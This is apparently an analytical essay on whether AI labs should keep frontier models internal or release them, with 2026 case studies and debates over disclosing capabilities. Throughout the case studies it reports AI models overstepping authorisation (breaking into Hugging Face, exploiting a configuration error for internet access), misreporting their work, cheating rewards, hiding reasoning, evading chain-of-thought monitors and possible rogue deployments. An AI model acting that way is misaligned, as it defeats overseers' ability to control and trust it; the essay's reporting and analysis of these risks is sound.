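Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, trains a model that makes its research 25% faster. If Northgate keeps the model internal for six months, it does seven and a half months' work and gains about six weeks on its nearest rival. If it releases the model immediately, the rival's researchers buy access and speed up by the same amount, so the gap between the labs doesn't change. If the model would earn $150 million a month, the six-month wait costs Northgate $900 million in revenue. With a model that doubles the speed of research, the same wait would gain six months.

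So secrecy becomes more attractive as models get better at research, though a stronger model would also earn more if Northgate sold it. The calculation also changes if the rival has an equally capable internal model, because Northgate then gains no lead by hiding its own.

Keeping a model internal also leaves Northgate more computing capacity for experiments, because it doesn't have to use chips to serve the model to customers. Rivals can't train their own models on its outputs because they never see them. Northgate also has time to build safeguards before anyone hostile can probe them.

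By keeping the model internal, Northgate gives up customer feedback as well as revenue. Customers try things that no tester thought of and complain when something breaks. Northgate also gives up outside scrutiny, so a flaw that independent researchers would have spotted may go unnoticed until it does damage. A restricted release recovers some of the revenue and feedback, but the lab still chooses who can examine the model.

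### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known decision to withhold a capable model in February 2019. It published a paper on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI had published its method, anyone who paid for the training could produce a similar model. Two recent graduates trained one before the full release, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

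When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of spreading hype and fear and of obstructing other scientists. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, which makes a commercial motive less likely but doesn't make a desire for publicity less likely. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the delay was justified, because the danger may always have been small, or the nine months before the full release may have given people time to prepare.

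The decisions of 2026 concern far more capable models, and mostly much shorter delays.

| Model | First public statement by the lab | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations | None for the Preview; Anthropic later sold Fable models to everyone and Mythos models to verified organisations |
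| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | A small group of testers for the strongest cyber features | From 3 September, without those features |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Testers, trusted partners and government work | 13 October, to paying customers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026, when OpenAI held it back | None known | None; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### Claude Mythos Preview

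Anthropic staff and senior officials knew about Mythos before the public did. Maheshwari and colleagues note that the model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April, so from 24 February at the latest. On 29 March Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos would make large cyberattacks more likely in 2026, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Big Tech Knows New AI Models Ripe For Cyberattacks*.

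Anthropic published a great deal about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that hardly anyone could use. The model card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A separate technical account explained how the model discovers, reproduces and patches vulnerabilities. Anthropic claims in *Claude Project Glasswing* that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Outsiders couldn't count them in April because responsible finders withhold details until there is a patch.

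Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access. Its outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

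Anthropic's safety reason was that defenders needed a head start. Willison quotes its warning that such capabilities would soon "proliferate, potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". The list of partners fits this reason well, since these companies write or protect much of the software that attackers would target. The prediction held up at least in part, because four months later OpenAI announced that it might have a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws on its own.

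The restriction also made commercial sense. The credits gave some of the world's largest software buyers a free trial, and three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell Claude through their cloud services. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised Mythos on the day of the announcement as "a fundamentally new model class". The high price suggests Mythos was expensive to run, in which case Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone. Google and Microsoft train competing models and both had access, so a wish to keep the model from competitors can't explain the whole arrangement, though OpenAI, Meta and xAI weren't among the named partners.

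Anthropic's announcement about Mythos drew opposite reactions. The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, compared it with the warning about GPT-2, whose abilities later models vastly exceeded, and invited readers to judge whether Claude was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. A law column from the firm Paul, Weiss treated the existence of a model too powerful to release as proof that talk of "AI hype" had been wrong. The second reaction is valuable to a company that sells AI, whether or not Anthropic sought it. But Axios had already named the model in March, so Anthropic could no longer have kept it quiet.

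Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, rejected the idea that the industry's warnings in general are publicity. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt," and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. He added that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe, but sincere people can still benefit from attention. His post is therefore useful evidence about whether Anthropic meant its warning, but much weaker evidence about why it published 244 pages.

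Anthropic's later releases are better evidence of why it restricted the new class of model. By November anyone could buy Fable 5.2, a model of that class, and only its less safeguarded counterpart, Mythos 5.2, was still limited to verified organisations. By then OpenAI had rated one of its own models as critically dangerous in cybersecurity, so Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions no longer achieved much. Instead it kept them on the version that could do the most harm. That fits the safety reason, though a company interested only in profit might well have offered the same two products.

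### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous almost as soon as it began to suspect it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI described tests from "the past few days" and said it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Astra having critical cyber capabilities. It said it was publishing this to be transparent with the public and with people who work on safety and security. Outsiders therefore learned roughly how capable the model was within a day of that conclusion, 27 days before they got access to it.

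Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused internal activities that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. The pause meant giving up some of the model's research benefit, which a lab keeps when it only delays a release.

OpenAI had suspected that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, after more tests, it formally gave the model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without anyone directing it at each stage. OpenAI sets this threshold and decides when a model has crossed it. Astra was the first model to get the rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

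OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber tools only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, other customers began to get Astra without those tools. The extra safety work was meant to stop malicious users and to keep the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself.

The commercial explanation is better documented here than for Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was courting customers for defensive cybersecurity, that it saw these sales as a critical revenue stream, and that they were a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. The testers were trying out restricted tools that OpenAI hoped to sell at scale. News reports that OpenAI's model can break into almost anything would not hurt these sales.

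OpenAI also promoted Astra's capabilities at its launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might eventually see Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence, and Altman described models as becoming "superhuman" at some things. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported alongside these remarks that Astra was also better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring.

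After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, and then reviewed the workloads one by one. This pause in internal work earned nothing and few customers would have noticed it, so neither sales nor publicity explains it. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it is the only source for how large these were. The company also had a selfish reason to be careful, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits or new laws. Still, of everything OpenAI did with Astra, the pause is the best evidence that safety concerns changed its behaviour at some expense.

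### Gemini 4 Argon

Google had already tried restricted access in July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model built to find and patch software flaws. It offered the model only to governments and trusted partners, to give defenders "a head start" (Google DeepMind, 2026), much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Three months after Mythos, labs were competing over models that most people couldn't use. The headline of *Google is launching three new AI models* (Tolomia, 2026) called Google's model a security tool "to rival Anthropic".

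Argon is a general model, and Google kept it restricted for less than two weeks. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon". The first users were trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program, Google's restricted-access scheme for cybersecurity. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, and members may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell it. These terms would stop a distiller as effectively as a criminal.

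Meanwhile, Google was using Argon internally. TechCentral.ie's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* lists coding, research and writing among the uses, and reports that the model helped quantum computing researchers beat a published baseline by 40% in one case. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's claim that Argon raised the number of code changes the company's AI agents submit by more than 35% and cut the number that engineers had to reverse by nearly a third. These are examples of what a lab gains from a model before its customers have it, but Google chose and measured them itself and published them to sell the model.

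On 13 October Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. People who use Gemini for free still can't get it.

Google's safety reason was that it was strengthening safeguards against misuse, prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in text the model reads) and misaligned behaviour by the model. Thirteen days is enough to find and fix weaknesses in such safeguards, but far too short for defenders around the world to patch their software. The argument for giving defenders a head start therefore suits Mythos and Flash Cyber but hardly applies to Argon.

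A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation. Google launched Argon at an introductory $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, about a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, and a company short of computing capacity wouldn't invite that much demand. The early announcement is easier to explain commercially. Google's previous flagship had missed its deadlines, OpenAI had launched Astra four weeks before, and customers who know that a strong, cheap Gemini is coming may put off signing with a competitor. Almost nobody could use the product in September, which Digital Trends called "one fairly big problem", but the announcement gave Google the publicity of a launch while leaving it until October to finish the safeguards.

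### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

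The decision fell within a wider pause. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back. A company that uses an AI agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want the agent to change its suppliers as well and leave that out of the summary, so OpenAI might have delayed the release even if it cared only about sales. The delay also hurt sales less than it might seem, because OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old. Publicity is the weakest explanation. Telling business customers that the newest agent oversteps its instructions is poor advertising, although it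 does support OpenAI's claim to take pacing seriously.

The models OpenAI did release are a better test of its motives. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI rates both as Critical in cybersecurity, and it made them available to paid subscribers immediately. Astra is also OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI.

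Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened its default limits in response. The company, which counts on security sales, concedes that these limits block some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

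According to the system card, the two new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they ran into when they report on their work. This is similar to one of the problems OpenAI gave as its reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. People outside OpenAI can't test that model, so they can't tell how much better its successor is. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

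In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for openly reporting the self-improvement rating. But he doubted that its precautions would be enough if they mattered most, and he thought it had no plan to repair the monitoring. OpenAI answers that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and holds models back when it needs more time. Before expanding internal use of Astra in Codex, it tested the model's behaviour, better isolated its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models and can stop them.

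The release also shows how labs can avoid choosing between selling a model and protecting it. In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations. In November OpenAI sold a model with its highest cyber rating to ordinary subscribers, but refused the riskiest requests and strengthened its protections against distillation. OpenAI gets revenue and feedback and, if the protections work, keeps most of the benefits of secrecy. It is unclear whether they do, because both new models resisted attempts to break their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI had to adjust them.

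### How far ahead the internal models are

Every lab has better models than the ones it sells, at least for a few weeks at a time, but it is much harder to find out how much better they are.

METR got the closest look at internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, when it had access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents doing significant engineering work inside the labs. On tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting an existing program, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

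METR also concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR's report is strong evidence that internal models matter, because an outside body examined them at four competing companies. It provides little evidence of how large the gap between internal and public models is, since METR's summary describes the agents' abilities in general terms and doesn't compare them with the public models of the day. The report also covers February and March, which is a long time ago at the current pace of AI development. METR thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are more promising than the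 usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. Those assessments will miss more if labs keep their best models internal for longer.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If that is right, the research benefit of having a model early has grown greatly. But the index doesn't show how much of this work needed an internal model and how much the Claude models available to paying customers could have done. The 26% figure also doesn't mean that research is 26% faster, because the slowest steps may be ones that people still do or that depend on how many chips are free.

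Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. No outsider is known to have checked the index, Google's figures on Argon's coding, or the success rates in OpenAI's internal browser test, although METR has reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of the risks from automated research. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures put an internal model on the same scale as released ones, but OpenAI calculated those figures itself. Each company chose which numbers to publish and has customers, investors or regulators to impress.

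*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is the most alarming account, though it gives no quantitative evidence. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests, learned to cheat for rewards in training, and hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some of the sources think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

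The report has too many sources to be easily dismissed as one faction's complaint, but they are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is vague. The best public evidence for the claim is that an unreleased Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and software has verified the proof. This shows what an internal model can do at its best, but not how the public Claude would have done with the same expert help and amount of computing.

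Publicity does not explain this episode well, because the sources accused their own executives of losing touch with the risks and said they feared the companies would choose profit over safety. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading that morning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, though the drop may have had other causes. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees.

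People inside the labs are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and offer outsiders only limited products for business, science or mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. This plan could appeal both to people worried about misuse and to people worried about losing a lead. It would also shut out independent testers and leave the lab with all of the research benefit.

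Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when doing so has downsides, as it did when it delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements.

Good evidence supports Anthropic's point. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI was also able, with modest effort, to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. METR thinks a current model would find this very hard, because the monitors read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes in the same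 way. This depends on the model's reasoning being honest, and by November Mills's sources were saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning.

Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models, as Infobae noted on the day of the Axios report. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before that report.

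## The argument that rivals would use a capability in private

If each lab keeps its best model to itself for a while, each has reason to suspect that its rivals are doing the same. People often use this suspicion to argue for disclosure. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, discovers that Heron can work out how to make dozens of poisons from chemicals that suppliers sell to anyone. If a competitor's model can do this too, somebody may already be using it, and the suppliers don't know to check their orders, so on this argument Northgate ought to disclose what it found.

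The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals have the capability, or soon will.
2. They would use it, or let others use it, without saying so.
3. This private use does more harm than there would be if the public knew about the capability.
4. Disclosure prevents more harm than it causes by informing people who lacked the capability.

A rival may be another lab, a government or a criminal group, and a premise that holds for one can fail for another. Even if all four premises hold, they don't determine how much Northgate should disclose. It could publish the capability level (Heron found routes to 30 of 50 test poisons), the method it used to train Heron, or Heron itself. People have used the argument to support each of these disclosures, although the suppliers need only the capability level.

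### Level, method or model

Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release, argued for publishing the level of capability in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument about more advanced systems in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Anthropic came close to this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. It described at length the model's abilities, which it expected to spread soon, but gave the model only to selected defenders.

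The case for publishing methods dates mostly from the months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. For *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed some of the people who argued for publishing methods. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code for building it. They reasoned that malicious actors could easily make their own and that defenders need to study the attack. Two young researchers rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same, which would make OpenAI's partial secrecy futile.

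Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, went further and released a model. He had criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his team released its own, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that this was a reason for openness. He may have changed his mind about the danger, but it is a little suspicious that both views led him to favour release.

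Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the most prominent recent defence of releasing models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia and, a little later, OpenAI. Google and Meta also signed. The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities", and that a broad community can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. Eight of the eleven outside organisations that received Mythos at its launch signed, so those eight already had a strong model for defence. Google and OpenAI signed while keeping their own best models closed. The letter asks policymakers not to restrict open weights but doesn't commit any signatory to releasing anything.

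Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approached American frontier performance. Anthropic didn't sign it. In the company's reply three days later, Amodei denied wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. He also fears private use, and wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. Publishing what Claude can do wouldn't stop the Chinese army from using such a model, and Amodei instead concludes that the United States should restrict chip sales, deter distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

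Amodei's measures would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, and open weights would help many of the signatories sell chips and hosting. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the discussion. That is a reason to examine each premise rather than who holds it.

### Who already has it

The first premise looks easy to support in 2026. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. People also keep finding the same tricks independently. Christiano recalls that chain-of-thought prompting appeared several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

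But the four-month figure is from a time when leading labs announce what their models can do and sell access to them. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, releasing a model helps make the first premise true, and the lag is poor evidence of how soon rivals would match a capability that no outsider has seen. A rival can also have everything it needs to build a capability without having built it, as Google and DeepMind did before GPT-3.

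Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for when an attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. Publication makes the most difference to actors in what they call a Goldilocks zone, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Which actors are in the zone depends on what the lab publishes. A new insight helps groups that were nearly able to find it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and model weights help those who can't afford to train the model.

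It is a mistake to assume that every rival has a capability because the most capable one does. A government's chemists may well know everything they could learn from Heron, but a small gang doesn't, and it would gain the most from a free copy.

Researchers also defend publication by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask which choice they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, several labs that each expect the others to publish soon may all publish something they would all rather have kept private. This is good advice for setting a norm, but it helps less when a lab already knows that a competitor is about to launch, because its own silence would then protect people for a few days at most.

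### Who would keep quiet

A company that sells AI loses money by keeping a capability private. In a piece that Willison (2026) quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued in June that labs have only a narrow window to earn enough from a model before it falls behind the frontier and margins shrink. He added that nobody is building $100 billion data centers to serve a hundred government-approved companies. Ball was objecting to official limits on access, but his argument is also a reason to doubt that a rival lab would keep a valuable capability private for long.

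It applies best to capabilities that customers want to buy. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more inside the lab. Kokotajlo adds that developers close to AGI (artificial general intelligence) would have other motives for secrecy. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Its developers would fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and a government that might shut them down. He also thinks secrecy will get easier, because a project whose AI does much of the research needs fewer people who could leak its secrets.

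In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Some disclosures in 2026, such as OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra, came much faster. But labs chose which cases to disclose, so these may not be typical.

A government or a criminal group has no customers to attract, so it can stay silent for as long as it can keep the secret. The second premise is therefore probably true of a competing lab for some months and of an intelligence service for years. Northgate's disclosure doesn't directly stop the rival in either case. It helps only if somebody else, such as the chemical suppliers, can act on the news.

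### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo worries less about the rival than about the lab making the decision. If a company trains AGI in secret, he expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for judging whether the system is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that this group believes is safe. If the group happens to be right about the system's goals, its members may have unprecedented power over everyone else. Neither danger requires a rival with the same capability, so his argument holds even if the first premise is false.

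He used to believe the opposite. He expected openness to start an intense race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety, and he thought the best protection was for good people to win first. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out despite any secrecy, just as Stalin learned of the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

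Kokotajlo wants chief executives to promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their models reach agreed benchmark scores, labs would do the following:

- They would publish their best internal results on every capability measure of interest.
- They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models they still use internally.
- They would publish a safety case, which is a written argument that the system doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

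The weights would stay private. He estimates that these measures would apply 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety cases and the models themselves. He concedes that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he expects project leaders to exaggerate this downside.

Critics of the proposal doubt the comparison with Stalin, because American labs presumably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A competing lab or an open-weight developer would then learn much more from internal scores than Beijing would. The scores would show which line of research works and help a rival raise the money to follow it. Giving thousands of researchers access to a model would also create opportunities to distill it. And one may not want to spread the secrets of the labs that spend most on safety.

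Defenders of disclosure have answers to most of these objections. A rule that binds every lab would put each at less of a disadvantage to its rivals than disclosing alone would. People in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, but the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. Limiting how much text each researcher can extract would make distillation difficult.

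The disagreement is about how much such disclosures would speed up rivals, which nobody has measured. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures suggest that scores alone give rivals some idea of what to pursue but not how to achieve it. Giving outsiders access to a model reveals more to rivals than publishing scores does, but it also brings more of the benefit Kokotajlo wants, because outsiders need access to look for misaligned behaviour.

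### Christiano's guesses

Christiano wrote his 2023 post at the request of his center's evaluations team, which later became METR, but he spoke only for himself. The post was about agents, language models that other software lets take actions step by step. He wanted the team to share its test tasks, the results for particular agents and frank descriptions of what the agents did well and badly. He would also share details of an agent's design that slightly improve on the state of the art, to the extent that they are hard to separate from the results. He didn't list ways of training better models, and he said he would hesitate to deliberately speed up the development of agents. The team left transcripts and the details of its agents out of its own publication that August. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

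His case for sharing rests on reasons that don't involve rivals. He argued that a lab that underestimates its own model will take too few precautions. It might protect the weights poorly, for example, or assume that the model can't tell a test from the real world. Governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do, and reckless policies are easier to defend when capabilities are unclear. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration.

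He thought the downside was small partly because progress now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He guessed that accelerating AI by one day through better agents slows later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day later on is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will then have dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention. On these guesses, the half day gained later exactly makes up for the day lost now. At 0.9, the world comes out 0.8 of a day ahead, and at 0, it loses the whole day. He considered the net effect ambiguous.

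He also argued that the people who push AI forward fastest have the least to learn from published evaluations, because they work with the models every day. The record is mixed. GPT-3's results in 2020 and the Navier–Stokes rumour in 2026 both changed what rival labs worked on, but both were surprises. A rival lab probably learns little it hadn't already assumed from another few points on a familiar benchmark.

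If Christiano's ratio is anywhere near right, labs should publish the level of most capabilities even when no rival has them, and the case for doing so doesn't need the argument about private use. That argument matters mainly for methods and models, which he wasn't proposing to share.

### Whether agents stayed legible

Christiano was also relaxed about speeding up agents because he expected them to be legible. A system that divides a task into understandable, written steps is easier to check than one that does the whole task inside a single large network. In the discussion of his post, he offered to bet that the gaps between a model's snap judgments, its chain of thought and its use of tools would keep widening. He guessed that training whole agents on their results would make only a marginal difference. A critic predicted that labs would use more reinforcement learning on complicated tasks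 and that chains of thought would reflect models' real reasoning less and less.

Christiano was right about how much written reasoning and tools would matter, since the reasoning models and coding agents of 2026 depend on both. The critic was more accurate about training. Beginning with o1, labs used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning itself, and this training became one of their main sources of progress.

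Models' reasoning is still partly legible, though people inside the labs report that the most advanced models sometimes hide it. The extra safety that Christiano expected from progress in agents now looks smaller than it did in 2023, which weakens his reason for tolerating design details in a published evaluation. His main argument doesn't depend on that extra safety. If anything, outsiders need capability results more when a model's reasoning is harder to trust.

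### The case for not publishing

Tamsin Leake, another AI safety researcher, thinks people who fear an AI takeover should share ideas about AI only in private, with colleagues they trust, or not at all. She argues that building a superintelligence that does what people want is much harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. Hardly any research, she thinks, helps only the people working on the harder one. In her view, an idea that helps both groups equally therefore makes things worse, even if it is about understanding models rather than improving them. She would make an exception for writing that persuades AI developers to stop.

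She has a good answer to the claim that rivals already know. People can hear of an idea without giving it much attention, and each new mention leads a few more of them to work on it. If that is right, the first premise is a matter of degree, and a lab can do harm by repeating something its rivals have read but largely ignored.

Other safety researchers objected that good ideas are scarce and that it is very hard to get anyone to adopt them. Developers ignore most of what they read because they can't tell which ideas work. The researchers also argued that a field can't think well about a problem while its members are afraid to talk. The first objection applies to a researcher who blogs about an idea without results, but not to a frontier lab, because a lab's announcement that something works gives others the evidence they lack. So Leake's policy seems too strict for most of the people she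 addressed, but more reasonable for the labs, at least for their methods.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Defenders of release often borrow from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw normally publish it after giving the software's maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice usually makes sense for software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Someone else is also likely to find the flaw, so keeping it secret achieves little.

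In other fields the defender is worse off. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Publishing the details of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped defenders even less, because knowing how to build one doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear bomb.

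Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles these cases because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor calls, and a forger who has the detector can discard whatever it catches. When Grover's developers filtered its articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many of them. Publication also helps defenders less if they could have discovered the danger themselves, and a company like Facebook often could because it has many AI researchers.

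They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, including seeing what labs are working on.

Their paper predates models that find software flaws by themselves. The comparison with computer security fits these models better, because a defender can use one to find a flaw and patch it. The fit is still imperfect, because publishing one flaw lets the software's maker fix it, while releasing a model that finds flaws lets attackers keep finding new ones. Defenders benefit more than attackers only if they find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

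The claim that defenders benefit most could be true of cyberattacks but not of biological ones. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while the defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. A lab that publishes the weights of a general model releases its cyber and biological abilities together, and people can remove whatever safeguards the lab added. Amodei doesn't claim to know whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, and wants tests before release to settle the question.

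### How sure a lab has to be

Put rough numbers on Heron's poisons. Let p be the chance that rivals already have the capability. If they do, their private use causes harm of 100, and disclosure prevents 30% of it because suppliers start to check orders. If they don't, disclosure tells them about it, which causes harm of 40. Disclosure is worthwhile if

30p > 40(1 − p), which gives p > 4/7, or about 57%.

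Now suppose Northgate publishes only the level. The suppliers can act on that just as well, but rivals learn much less, so the cost falls to 10:

30p > 10(1 − p), which gives p > 1/4.

In general, if disclosure prevents harm b when rivals have the capability and causes harm c when they don't, it reduces expected harm only if the probability p that they have it exceeds c/(b + c). Releasing Heron itself might help defenders more (b = 50) but also reach the gang (c = 150), so p would have to exceed 75%.

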